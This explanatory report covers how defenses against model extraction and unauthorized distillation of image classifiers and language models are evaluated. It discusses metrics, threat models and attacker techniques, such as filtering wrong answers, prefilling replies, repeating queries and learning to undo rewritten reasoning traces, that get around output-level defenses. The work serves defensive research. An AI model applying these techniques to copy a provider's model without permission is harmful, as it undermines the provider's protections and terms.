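# Evaluating defenses against model extraction and distillation when the attacker adapts

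## How models are copied through their outputs

Model extraction, or model stealing, means building an exact or approximate copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. Many commercial models sit behind an API, an interface through which a customer's program sends an input and receives an output. This lets the owner sell the answers while keeping secret the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. But anyone with an account can save those answers and train another model on them. The model under attack is the teacher, and the attacker's model is the student. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls them the target model and the substitute model, and older papers use the terms victim, oracle and clone.

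Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and the technique itself is legitimate. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to compress a large, slow model into a small one that is cheaper to run. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its own reasoning model into six smaller open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, training them for two or three passes over 800,000 samples (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Distillation becomes contentious when the owner of the original model has not agreed to it, as several AI companies alleged in 2026 about rivals copying their models. From here on, "distillation" means distillation without permission unless otherwise stated.

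### An image classifier

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. It first computes a raw score for each class, the logit $z_i$, and then a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is a temperature, normally 1. Suppose a classifier has only three classes, and a photograph of a BMW produces the logits 5 for "BMW", 2 for "garbage truck" and −1 for "carrot". The softmax gives about 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. An API that returns all three probabilities returns a soft label, while one that returns only "BMW" returns a hard label. Some APIs return a confidence score for only the top class or the top few. Others return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the $q_i$, which at $T=1$ differ from the logits only by a constant shared by all classes.

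The classes in this example (though not the numbers) come from Hinton and colleagues. They observed that a model is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. A student can learn from such ratios how the teacher generalizes. Raising the temperature makes them easier to learn from. At $T=3$, the same logits give roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single number in the student, its bias for that class, it recognized 98.6% of the threes in the test set. It had learned about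 threes from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

Extraction applies the same procedure to somebody else's model. The attacker gathers unlabeled pictures, sends them to the API, and stores each picture $x$ with the reply $y$. Then the attacker trains a student $\hat f$ to make the cross-entropy small:

$$H(y,\hat f(x)) = -\sum_k y_k \log \hat f(x)_k$$

The label $y$ can be soft, meaning the teacher's whole list of probabilities, or hard, meaning 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all others. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) ran a small extraction experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny color pictures in ten classes. The attacker had the 50,000 training pictures without their labels, asked the teacher about 4,000 of them, and trained a student on the replies alone. The student classified 86.51% of the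 test pictures correctly, compared with 95.75% for the teacher.

The attacker's pictures do not have to come from the teacher's training data. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes the Knockoff Nets attack, in which the attacker does not know the training data, the teacher's architecture, or what the classes mean. The attacker sends the teacher photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and keeps the complete probability vector for each.

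Soft labels may not always add as much to hard ones as the MNIST result suggests. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) repeated the Knockoff Nets attack with as many queries as the teacher had training examples, and compared students trained on soft labels, hard labels and the true labels. The attacker gained little from the teacher beyond the labels themselves. The two findings are consistent if soft labels help most when labeled examples are scarce.

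### A language model doing arithmetic

A language model generates text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, then draws one and appends it. The full list of probabilities at each step is a soft label, while each token in the text that a customer reads is a hard label. Early APIs commonly returned log-probabilities along with the text, but many providers have since restricted them (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*), so an attacker today usually has little besides the text.

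Text is enough for supervised fine-tuning, which is the usual way to distill a language model. The attacker starts from an existing model and continues its training on pairs of prompt and response, raising the probability of each response token given everything before it. In symbols, the attacker adjusts the student's parameters $\theta_S$ to minimize

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t};\theta_S)$$

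where the sum runs over the $N$ tokens that the teacher wrote.

In one problem from the GSM8K benchmark, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, sixteen people share them equally, and the task is to find how many each person eats. A teacher model might reply that 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, that 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and that 96 / 16 = 6, so the answer is 6. The attacker saves the question with the reply, repeats this for several thousand problems, fine-tunes a small model on the saved pairs, and tests it on problems that were not among them.

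Distillers most want a model's reasoning trace, the working that comes before the answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports that a model with six billion parameters solved 20.6% of the GSM8K test problems after fine-tuning on worked solutions, but only 5.2% after fine-tuning to give the final answer directly. People wrote those solutions, so the result is weaker evidence about a teacher model's traces than about intermediate steps in general. The benefit was smaller on the harder problems of the MATH benchmark. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reports that training on full solutions raised accuracy by a relative 10% over training on questions and answers alone.

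Nearly every language-model experiment on the subject uses two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. It is hard for people too. In a small trial by Hendrycks and colleagues, a student who disliked mathematics solved 8 of 20 problems, and a three-time gold medalist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. Every MATH solution ends in a boxed answer that a program can check. This helps evaluators, but it also helps attackers who have the reference answers, because they can run the same check on the teacher's outputs.

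### What the attacker is after

"Copying a model" covers several aims, and a defense can frustrate one while doing nothing about another. Jagielski and colleagues sorted them by how closely the copy must follow the original. The loosest is task accuracy. Over inputs $x$ with true answers $y$, the attacker wants a large value of

$$\Pr\left[\arg\max \hat f(x) = y\right]$$

so the student should be right as often as the teacher, or more often. A stricter aim is fidelity, agreement with the teacher $f$ on individual answers:

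$$\Pr\left[\arg\max \hat f(x) = \arg\max f(x)\right]$$

Accuracy and fidelity conflict wherever the teacher is wrong, because a student built for fidelity should reproduce the teacher's mistakes rather than correct them. Fidelity matters to an attacker who wants to use the copy to prepare further attacks, such as finding inputs that fool the original. Training can achieve fidelity only up to a point. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the teacher's exact training setup, including its random seeds. The copies still agreed with the teacher on at most 93.7% of test pictures, because the hardware introduces some randomness.

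The strictest attackers go after the parameters. For simple models this can be schoolbook algebra. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked logistic regression, a model that turns $d$ input numbers into the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)})$. Rearranged, this reads

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta$$

Each query therefore yields one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknowns $w$ and $\beta$, and $d+1$ random queries are very likely to determine them all. Against models the researchers had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's service, the attack needed 650 queries for one model and 1,485 for another, and the copies matched the originals on every input tested. When the API returned only hard labels, the attacks still worked, but they needed up to 100 times more queries for some kinds of model.

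It is hard to recover all of a large network's parameters from its outputs. Queries alone can never identify the exact original, because many different parameter settings produce identical behavior (for example, one can double the weights going into certain neurons and halve those coming out). But an attacker can still recover part of a model. A language model's last layer multiplies an internal vector of $h$ numbers by a matrix to get one logit for each vocabulary entry, and the vocabulary is much larger than $h$. However many prompts the attacker sends, the logit lists lie in a space of only $h$ dimensions, so counting the independent ones reveals $h$. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this to recover the final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, up to a linear transformation, for under $20. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs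 in response. The final layer is a small fraction of such a model, and Carlini and colleagues say that earlier methods for full recovery do not scale to production language models.

Distillation mostly serves the first aim. A company that distills a rival's language model wants a capable student and has no use for the rival's errors, so it loses nothing by discarding every response with a wrong answer. This filtering weakens defenses that work by inserting errors.

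### Where a defender can step in

Some defenses leave the model's outputs unchanged. Providers cap the number of requests, watch for groups of accounts that behave alike, and enforce terms of service that forbid training on the outputs. Providers can also watermark the text with a statistical pattern so that they can later recognize a model trained on it, but this gives them evidence of copying only after the copy exists.

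Providers can also withhold information, for example by restricting access to log-probabilities or reasoning traces. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT, Claude and Gemini models return a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the trace itself.

Output-level defenses alter the returned material to make it worse training data while keeping it useful to customers. For a classifier, this can mean distorting the probabilities. For a language model, it can mean choosing slightly different tokens during generation or rewriting the trace afterwards. The distinction between altering and withholding output isn't sharp, and Libon and colleagues count trace summaries as output-level defenses already in use. This report focuses on output-level defenses and covers monitoring, watermarks and withholding only where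 they change what an attacker receives.

Altering outputs to stop attackers can also harm customers, because both often want the same thing. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof. A researcher may need it for a paper and an attacker may need it for a training set, so removing steps makes it less useful to both.

### The unknown student

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) observes that in trace distillation, the defender controls only the traces that the teacher emits. The attacker then picks the base model, decides which responses to keep and how heavily to weight them, chooses the training objective, and may add further stages of training. These choices make up the student recipe, which the defender does not see. Anyone who publishes a defense must therefore test it on a different student from the one the real attacker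 will use, so the results are limited evidence that the defense will work in practice.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) state in *Antidistillation Sampling* that they do not expect to know the student's architecture in advance. They tuned their defense on a proxy student from the Qwen family of models and tested it on a student from the Llama family, which is a fair check on whether the effect carries over between architectures. However, they used only a single round of fine-tuning on unmodified traces. Libon and colleagues found that the output-level defenses for language models they reviewed were similarly tested against a simulated attacker that sends each prompt once and trains on the resulting text without filtering or repairing it. A student trained this way is passive, whereas an adaptive attacker knows how the defense works and adjusts the queries, data processing and training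 to it.

The attacker's training recipe can matter a lot even when there is no defense. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Jagielski and colleagues also trained students with MixMatch, which adds guessed labels for the thousands of pictures the attacker never asked about to the training data. With the same 4,000 queries, accuracy rose from 86.51% to 93.29%, and with only 250 it rose from 53.35% to 87.98%. A test of the plain recipe alone would have understated how much an attacker can learn from 250 answers.

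## Measuring what a defense protects and what it costs

The simplest measure of protection is the student's task accuracy after training on defended outputs, and lower is better for the defender. This score has to be compared with what the student would have achieved on undefended outputs. If a student scores 50% on GSM8K, the defense had a large effect if undefended outputs would have taken it to 80%, but almost none if they would have taken it to 51%. Evaluators therefore train a second student on undefended outputs, with the same base model, prompts and recipe. The accuracy lost is the second student's score minus the first's.

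Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, divides the two scores instead. The study compares nine simple settings of defenses for language models, which include paraphrasing the answers, slipping in wrong ones and stripping out the reasoning. Each gets a score for "distillation effectiveness":

$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{S_{\text{defended}}}{S_{\text{undefended}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the defense did nothing.

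Fidelity, or agreement with the teacher, depends on which inputs the evaluator chooses. The Fashion-MNIST copies that Jagielski and colleagues made matched the teacher on 93.7% of ordinary test images, but on only 73.6% of images altered to fool the teacher and 65.7% of random-noise images. Accuracy alone accounts for much of the 93.7%, because two classifiers that are each right about 90% of the time, as these were, must agree on at least 80% of the test images.

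An evaluator can also fix the accuracy and count the queries the attacker needs to reach it. If a student needs $N_0(a)$ queries to reach accuracy $a$ on undefended outputs and $N_1(a)$ on defended ones, the defense multiplies the number of queries by $N_1(a)/N_0(a)$. The evaluator can then use the API's prices to convert the query counts into a monetary cost. This measure takes a lot of compute, because the evaluator has to train students at many query budgets.

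A student's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher can rank the same two defenses in opposite orders. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the teacher gets 90 right. Under defense A, the student gets 80 right, including 78 that the teacher also got right, and repeats one of the teacher's ten mistakes, so the two agree on 79 questions. Under defense B, the student gets 77 right, all of which the teacher also got right, and repeats eight of the mistakes, so they agree on 85. Defense B is better against a company that wants a capable model, because the student is less accurate, but defense A is better against someone who wants a stand-in for planning attacks on the original, because the student matches the teacher less often.

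Accuracy at a fixed budget can also rank defenses differently from the number of queries needed to reach a fixed accuracy. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the student reaches 60% after 5,000 queries under defense C and 65% under defense D, but needs 8,000 queries to reach 70% under C and 20,000 under D. An evaluator who stops at 5,000 queries because the benchmark has about that many training problems will prefer C.

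### Retained gain

Neither the accuracy lost nor Jiang's ratio takes account of what the student could do before it saw any teacher output. Retained gain does:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{S_{\text{defended}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}{S_{\text{undefended}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{baseline}}$ is the student's score before distillation. A retained gain of 1 means the student improved as much as it would have without the defense, and 0 means training on the defended outputs did not improve it. The numbers below are invented and assume that the student scores 40% before distillation and 60% after distillation on undefended outputs.

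| Defended student | Accuracy lost | Jiang's ratio | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5 points | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 42% | 18 points | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 34% | 26 points | 0.57 | −0.30 |

The student at 42% started at 40%, so it has come only a tenth of the way to 60%. Its ratio of 0.70 makes it look as if the attacker kept most of what there was to steal, but the ratio would be 0.67 even if the student had learned nothing from the outputs. The ratio also doesn't show whether undefended distillation helped. If it didn't, there was nothing to protect, and retained gain has no meaning either.

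The student at 34% looks like the defender's best result, but no sensible attacker would accept it. The attacker still has the original base model, and a quick test on held-out problems will show that training made it worse. The rational response is to throw the data away and keep the model that scores 40%. The attacker's result is therefore

$$\max(S_{\text{defended}},\, S_{\text{baseline}})$$

and pushing the student from 40% down to 34% gains the defender nothing.

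Jiang reports a real case. After training on answers without reasoning, the student scored 31.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, which Jiang notes is substantially worse than its base model. Libon and colleagues observe that an attacker would not use traces that leave a student below its baseline, because they look useless. For one such defense, they also found that simple cleaning lifted the student back above the baseline. A negative retained gain may therefore reflect a poorly trained student rather than worthless data.

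The result also depends on how the evaluator measures the baseline. Savani and colleagues found that base models score very low without distillation, so they put worked examples in the prompt to show the expected output format. This measures the student's ability before distillation more fairly. If the 40% model in the table had scored only 20% because it did not use the expected format, the retained gain for the student at 42% would have been 0.55 instead of 0.10.

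A stricter baseline is a model trained with everything the attacker could get without the teacher. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and counted the attack as a success only if the student beat a model trained on ImageNet's public labels. Their best student reached 64.5%, two points higher than the 62.5% from the same training on the public labels.

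### What customers lose

A defense's harm to customers is usually measured by the fall in the teacher's accuracy, which Jiang expresses as a proportion of the undefended score. Replacing 30% of the answers with deliberately wrong ones lowered the teacher's MATH-500 score by 23.5%, while the student's score fell only from 67.8% to 66.6%. Removing the reasoning hurt the student far more, but the teacher's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang reports an average loss of 31.1% for this defense across math, coding and conversation, which understates the loss for a customer who only needs math.

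That fall is odd because Jiang describes the defense as removing the reasoning after the teacher has finished writing, which should leave the final answer unchanged. If the filter often damaged the answers too, the student was learning from wrong answers as well as answers without reasoning, and the experiment is weaker evidence about hiding reasoning than it appears.

A classifier can keep its accuracy and still return bad probabilities. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, therefore measure both the added classification error and the L1 distance between the clean probabilities $y$ and the returned ones $\tilde y$:

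$$\|\tilde y-y\|_1=\sum_i|\tilde y_i-y_i|$$

Suppose the clean output is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and the API returns (0.50, 0.10, 0.40). The top class is unchanged, so the defense adds no classification error, but the L1 distance is 0.80 out of a possible 2. This doesn't affect a customer who only uses the label, but a customer who sends every answer below 80% confidence to a human checker now has to pay for a check.

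Defenses rank differently depending on whether the limit is set on added teacher error or on L1 distance. Mazeika and colleagues compared MAD, which alters the probabilities to misdirect the copy's training updates, with Adaptive Misinformation, which uses a second network trained to give wrong probabilities. On CIFAR-10, MAD protected better when five points of added teacher error were allowed, with copies reaching 22.6% error against 16.3% under Adaptive Misinformation. When an L1 distance of 0.5 was allowed, Adaptive Misinformation did better, with 12.1% error against 9.5% under MAD. Another defense, Reverse Sigmoid, looked efficient by classification error but needed such large distortions that Mazeika and colleagues call it unusable in practice.

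A defense that rewrites reasoning traces can raise the teacher's measured accuracy while making the product worse. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues reported that their trace-rewriting defense raised the teacher's GSM8K accuracy from 88.8% to 91.6% and cut the student's from 57.7% to 8.6%. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found in *The Distillation Game* that the median length of the rewritten traces in the public training data had fallen from 240 words to 2, which leaves a customer almost no working to check.

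To measure this kind of loss, Allouah and colleagues had a language model grade traces from 1 to 5. They told it to consider whether a reader can identify each step, see why it is relevant and check it, and to ignore length and style. A person also graded 30 of the traces without knowing which defense had produced them. The two sets of grades differed by 0.40 points on average, which is reasonable agreement, though the sample is small.

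Some defenses also slow the teacher down because they run another model during generation. Antidistillation sampling, proposed by Savani and colleagues, needs two passes through a proxy student for every token. They estimated that this doubles the computation when the proxy is about half the teacher's size. Allouah and colleagues measured 2.93 times the usual generation time on GSM8K and 3.85 times on MATH.

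Customers who get a wrong answer may pay to ask again, so an attacker can also repeat prompts without exceeding normal use. Libon and colleagues define a matched-utility budget as the number of prompts multiplied by the average number of tries a legitimate user needs to get a correct answer. If that average were 1.5, an attacker with 5,000 prompts could make 7,500 calls without using the API more heavily than an honest customer would for the same prompts. The calculation assumes that customers can recognize a wrong answer; those who can't will act on it instead of asking again.

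### The curve of utility against student accuracy

Most defenses have a strength setting, and each setting produces a pair of numbers, teacher accuracy and student accuracy. Plotting these pairs gives a curve that shows how far student accuracy falls for each point of teacher accuracy lost. The better defense is the one with lower student accuracy at the same teacher accuracy. Comparing defenses at the same strength setting would be meaningless, because the same setting can affect teacher accuracy very differently. When Allouah and colleagues halved the size of the proxy student in antidistillation sampling and kept the strength the same, teacher accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82% to 21%.

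The curve should be compared with another method's, since enough damage to the teacher will hurt any student. Savani and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with temperature sampling, in which a higher temperature makes the teacher's choice of tokens more random. On GSM8K, temperature sampling pushed the student below its baseline only when the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%, while antidistillation sampling did so with the teacher at 70%.

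Comparing defenses at a single teacher accuracy can mislead because their curves can cross. For example, suppose an undefended teacher scores 90%. At 80% teacher accuracy, defense E leaves the student at 50% and defense F leaves it at 45%. At 88%, E leaves it at 52% and F at 57%. A provider willing to give up ten points should choose F, and one willing to give up only two should choose E. A paper that reported only the comparison at 80% would lead the second provider to choose the wrong defense. The range of teacher accuracies matters too. Libon and colleagues call any setting that keeps the teacher at 70% or above "high-utility", which allows a drop of up to 20 points. Few paying customers would probably accept that.

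### Variation between training runs

Two students trained on the same data with different random seeds will get different scores, so a small gap between defenses may be due to chance. Allouah and colleagues report that, on GSM8K, antidistillation sampling protects better against a passive student than their own defense, Product-of-Experts, which needs less compute. Against a student that gives more weight to useful traces, they report that antidistillation sampling protects slightly worse. That student scored 51.5% under antidistillation sampling and 49.5% under Product-of-Experts, with standard errors of about 1.5 and 1.2 points over three seeds. These results are stronger evidence that the gap between the defenses narrows than that their ranking reverses.

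Three runs also give a poor estimate of how much scores vary between runs. On MATH, passive students trained on Product-of-Experts outputs averaged 9.0%, with a standard error of 2.9 points. For three runs, the standard 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, or about 12 points, which is more than the average.

Retained gain magnifies such noise when distillation has little effect. If undefended outputs raise the student's score from 40% to 60%, a one-point error in the defended score shifts retained gain by 0.05. If they raise it only to 42%, the same error shifts retained gain by 0.5. Small test sets add to the noise. Jiang's student trained without reasoning scored 93.9% on a coding benchmark, above the undefended student's 91.5%, but the benchmark has only 164 problems, so the gap is a difference of four problems.

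Averages over seeds may also understate the threat. An attacker can train several students, test them and keep the best.

### Whether slowing the attacker is enough

Many defenses leave the attacker able to reach the same accuracy at a higher price. Whether that is a success depends on what the attacker would do otherwise. Libon and colleagues argue that evaluators should set budgets by what an attacker could afford relative to the next-best alternative, such as training a comparable model from scratch. If distillation without a defense costs $C_{\text{distill}}$, reaching the same accuracy without the teacher costs $C_{\text{alone}}$, and the defense multiplies the cost of distillation by $k$, then distillation stops being worthwhile when

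$$k \cdot C_{\text{distill}} > C_{\text{alone}}$$

There are good reasons to value even a smaller $k$. An attacker who needs four times as many calls will probably need more accounts and more time, which gives the provider more chances to notice. Libon and colleagues point out that good prompts are expensive to produce at scale, so a defense that forces the attacker to find new ones adds costs beyond the API bill. They treat all local computation as free, but real attackers pay for hardware and engineers. A copy that arrives months late may also be worth much less if the provider has released a better model by then.

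The main argument against relying on higher attacker costs is that distillation can remain much cheaper than training without the teacher. Jiang puts the price of a few thousand API queries at tens of dollars. Suppose a larger distillation effort costs \$100,000 and training without the teacher costs \$20 million (both figures invented). A defense that quadruples the attacker's cost still leaves distillation 50 times cheaper, and it would have to multiply that cost by more than 200 to make distillation the more expensive option. Better training can also cancel the increase by reducing the number of answers the attacker needs. On CIFAR-10, MixMatch beat plain training with a sixteenth as many answers. The attacker also pays only once for a lasting copy, while the defense burdens customers on every call.

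A modest slowdown can protect a narrow classifier if the attacker could label the data cheaply without the teacher, but such a classifier is also less worth stealing. A modest slowdown seems less likely to protect a large language model. Where training without the teacher costs hundreds of times more than distillation, a defense has to make distillation more expensive by a similar factor or keep the student below a useful accuracy at any budget the attacker can afford.

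## Specifying what the attacker knows and can do

The attacker's budget is only one of the assumptions behind a test result. The claim that a defense works can't be evaluated until its designers say which attackers they want to stop. For example, adding wrong answers to a model's output may stop an attacker who trains on every answer, but not one who can filter out the wrong ones.

A threat model is a description of the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They write about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, but their advice also applies to extraction and distillation. They warn that without a threat model, claims about a defense are often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Designers who never specify an attacker can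 dismiss any successful attack by saying they meant a weaker attacker. But if they claim to stop every possible attacker, the claim is false, because no change to a model's outputs can stop someone from copying its parameters from the provider's servers.

Protection measured against a naive attacker is the most that a defense provides, because a stronger attacker can always use the naive method too. Jiang specifies a "naive" attacker with API access, a base model and enough compute for supervised fine-tuning, but mistakenly describes the results as a lower bound on how effective the defenses are. Allouah and colleagues test an attacker who only reweights the traces. They correctly call the leakage they measured a lower bound, because any more elaborate attacker could also reweight the traces.

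### The attacker's attributes

The table lists what an evaluator has to settle about an attacker's knowledge and capabilities, with a weak and a strong version of each.

| Attribute | Weak attacker | Strong attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the defense | Does not suspect one | Has read the paper and the code |
| Knowledge of its secrets | None | Has the key, random seed or proxy student |
| Queries | One per prompt | Many per prompt |
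| Distinct prompts | One benchmark's training problems | A large private collection |
| Interface | Sends a prompt and receives text | Can also start the reply, change sampling settings or read probabilities |
| Own compute | One round of fine-tuning | Many training runs and later training stages |
| Starting model | A small base model | A model that already reasons well |
| Other training data | None | Public solutions, or outputs from other teachers |
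| Checking answers | Cannot tell right from wrong | Has reference answers or a program that tests them |

Attackers differ in how much they know about the defense. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) considers an attacker who notices that the traces have an odd style and has another language model rewrite them. This attacker doesn't need to know how the defense works. An attacker who does know can also run the defense on an open model to produce pairs of clean and defended traces, then train a model to turn defended traces back into clean ones.

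The attacker's ability to check answers varies just as much between studies. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) adapts antidistillation sampling to image classifiers. Its attacker has images like the teacher's training data and can choose any student architecture, but has no true labels, so it can only imitate the probabilities the teacher returns. Allouah and colleagues let their attacker measure the student's loss on held-out problems, which shows which traces are worth learning from. Both choices are reasonable, but the difference makes the results hard to compare.

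An evaluator should also state what the defender knows about the attacker. In Ullah and Khojasteh's experiments, the proxy student always had the same architecture as the attacker's student, so the defender in effect knew the attacker's architecture. Savani and colleagues gave the defender less help in a test where the proxy and the student came from different model families.

### Query budget, data budget and interface profile

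Libon and colleagues propose writing a threat model as a triple $(Q, D, P)$. The query budget $Q$ is the total number of calls the attacker can make to the teacher. The data budget $D$ is the number of distinct prompts available. The interface profile $P$ describes what the attacker can send, what the provider does to the output, and what comes back. The threat model limits only calls and prompts. The attacker can filter text, repair it and train the student without limit, because the provider controls access to the API but not what happens on the attacker's machines.

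Most papers report a single dataset size, which doesn't show how the attacker got the data. A set of 10,000 responses could come from 10,000 prompts asked once, from 2,500 prompts asked four times each, or from 20,000 calls with half the responses discarded. These attackers have different costs and will probably end up with different student models. When $Q$ is larger than $D$, the attacker can repeat prompts that got bad answers, and when $Q$ is smaller, the attacker has to choose which prompts to send and can pick the most informative ones.

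Savani and colleagues tested their defense with 5,231 GSM8K problems, each asked once, so $Q$ and $D$ were equal. Libon and colleagues see no particular reason to keep them equal, because extra calls are easier to get than good new prompts. In their retest of antidistillation sampling, changing $Q$ alone cut the student's accuracy loss from about 40% to a few percent at the milder settings.

Reported attacks are far larger than these experiments and vary greatly in size. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had made 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, while Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini. The Claude total is about 3,000 times the GSM8K budget, and the Gemini total is about 19 times. Both totals count calls, so they are weak evidence of how many distinct prompts the attackers had.

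The interface profile covers three stages. An API may let the customer write a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), set the temperature, hold a conversation over several turns, or "prefill" the reply by supplying its first words. The provider may then filter, shorten or summarize the model's output. The API then returns text, sometimes with log-probabilities or records of the tools the model used. Each of these details can determine whether a defense works. Libon and colleagues found that prefilling one word, "First", helped the attacker recover most of what antidistillation sampling was protecting. DeepSeek's API offers prefilling, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so the same defense could protect one company's model and not the other's. A provider that adds a feature to its API therefore has to retest its defense.

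The triple doesn't specify several rows of the table, including the starting model, the attacker's other data and what the attacker knows about the defense. The rule that computation isn't counted doesn't settle whether the attacker can check answers either, because reference answers are data. Yet in some of Libon and colleagues' experiments, the attacker repeats the prompts that produced wrong answers, which requires recognizing wrong answers. A complete threat model has to state these things alongside $Q$, $D$ and $P$.

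Allouah and colleagues limit the attacker in another way. They hold the prompts and the interface fixed and restrict how far the attacker's weighted training data may depart from what the teacher released:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{eff}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{rel}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]\le\rho$$

Here $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ is the distribution of responses the teacher releases to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ is the distribution the student effectively trains on, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between them. A passive student has $\rho=0$. If the attacker keeps only the best fraction $\alpha$ of the responses to each prompt, the divergence is $\ln(1/\alpha)$, so keeping half requires a $\rho$ of 0.69 and keeping a tenth requires 2.30. The limit works well for an attacker who selects from the released traces but poorly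 for one who rewrites them, because the rewritten text may be something the teacher would never produce.

### The retries an honest customer would need

The matched-utility budget of Libon and colleagues sets $Q$ by giving the attacker as many tries as an honest customer would need. Suppose the teacher answers prompt $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, independently on each attempt. The expected number of tries up to the first correct answer is then $1/p_i$, and the budget for all $D$ prompts is

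$$Q_{\text{matched}}=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{1}{p_i}$$

If the teacher answers each prompt correctly 80% of the time, this comes to $1/0.8 = 1.25$ queries per prompt, or 6,250 queries for 5,000 prompts.

A teacher with the same average accuracy can need many more tries if some prompts are harder than others. Suppose it always answers half of the prompts correctly and answers the other half correctly 60% of the time. Its accuracy is still 80%, but the average number of tries is $(1 + 1.67)/2 = 1.33$. If it succeeds 98% of the time on three quarters of the prompts and 26% of the time on the rest, accuracy is again 80% and the average rises to 1.73. The average rises because lowering a prompt's success rate from 80% to 60% adds 0.42 of a try, while raising it from 80% to 100% removes only 0.25. An evaluator therefore needs a success rate for each prompt, because overall accuracy gives only a minimum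 for the average number of tries.

A prompt that the teacher never gets right would make the sum infinite, so Libon and colleagues stopped after 16 attempts and averaged over the prompts solved by then. These were more than 90% of the total as long as the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. This method makes their estimate too low. A prompt with a 5% success rate needs 20 attempts on average, but in 44% of cases all 16 attempts fail and the prompt drops out. Otherwise, it contributes an average of only 7.4 attempts. At a much stronger setting, the teacher solved just 67% of the prompts within 16 attempts, and even the truncated average exceeded four queries per prompt.

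The budget grows with the strength of the defense, so a provider that distorts its outputs more also has to tolerate more repeated queries. However, some customers give up after one bad answer. An undefended teacher needs retries too, so a fair comparison applies the same rule to the undefended student. The calculation doesn't work for a deterministic defense such as Ullah and Khojasteh's, which returns identical probabilities every time it receives the same picture. Asking again helps neither the customer nor the attacker, so the evaluator has to choose $Q$ on other grounds. Even where the rule applies, it only gives a minimum, since a rich attacker can buy more calls than an honest customer would need.

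### What a defender may keep secret

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. Kerckhoffs's principle, as cryptographers now state it, is that a system should remain secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The reason is that users can change a key quickly, but the rest of the system is hard to hide, because many people work with it, and slow to replace.

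Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and require two things of an acceptable secret: the defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to learn anything about it by querying the system. Drawing new random numbers for each query is acceptable, but adding the same random vector to every output is not, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can find the vector by subtraction.

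Defense methods sometimes leak. Libon and colleagues cite a leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which exposed two output-level defenses. One added fake tool definitions to the prompt, and the other summarized the model's reasoning between tool calls.

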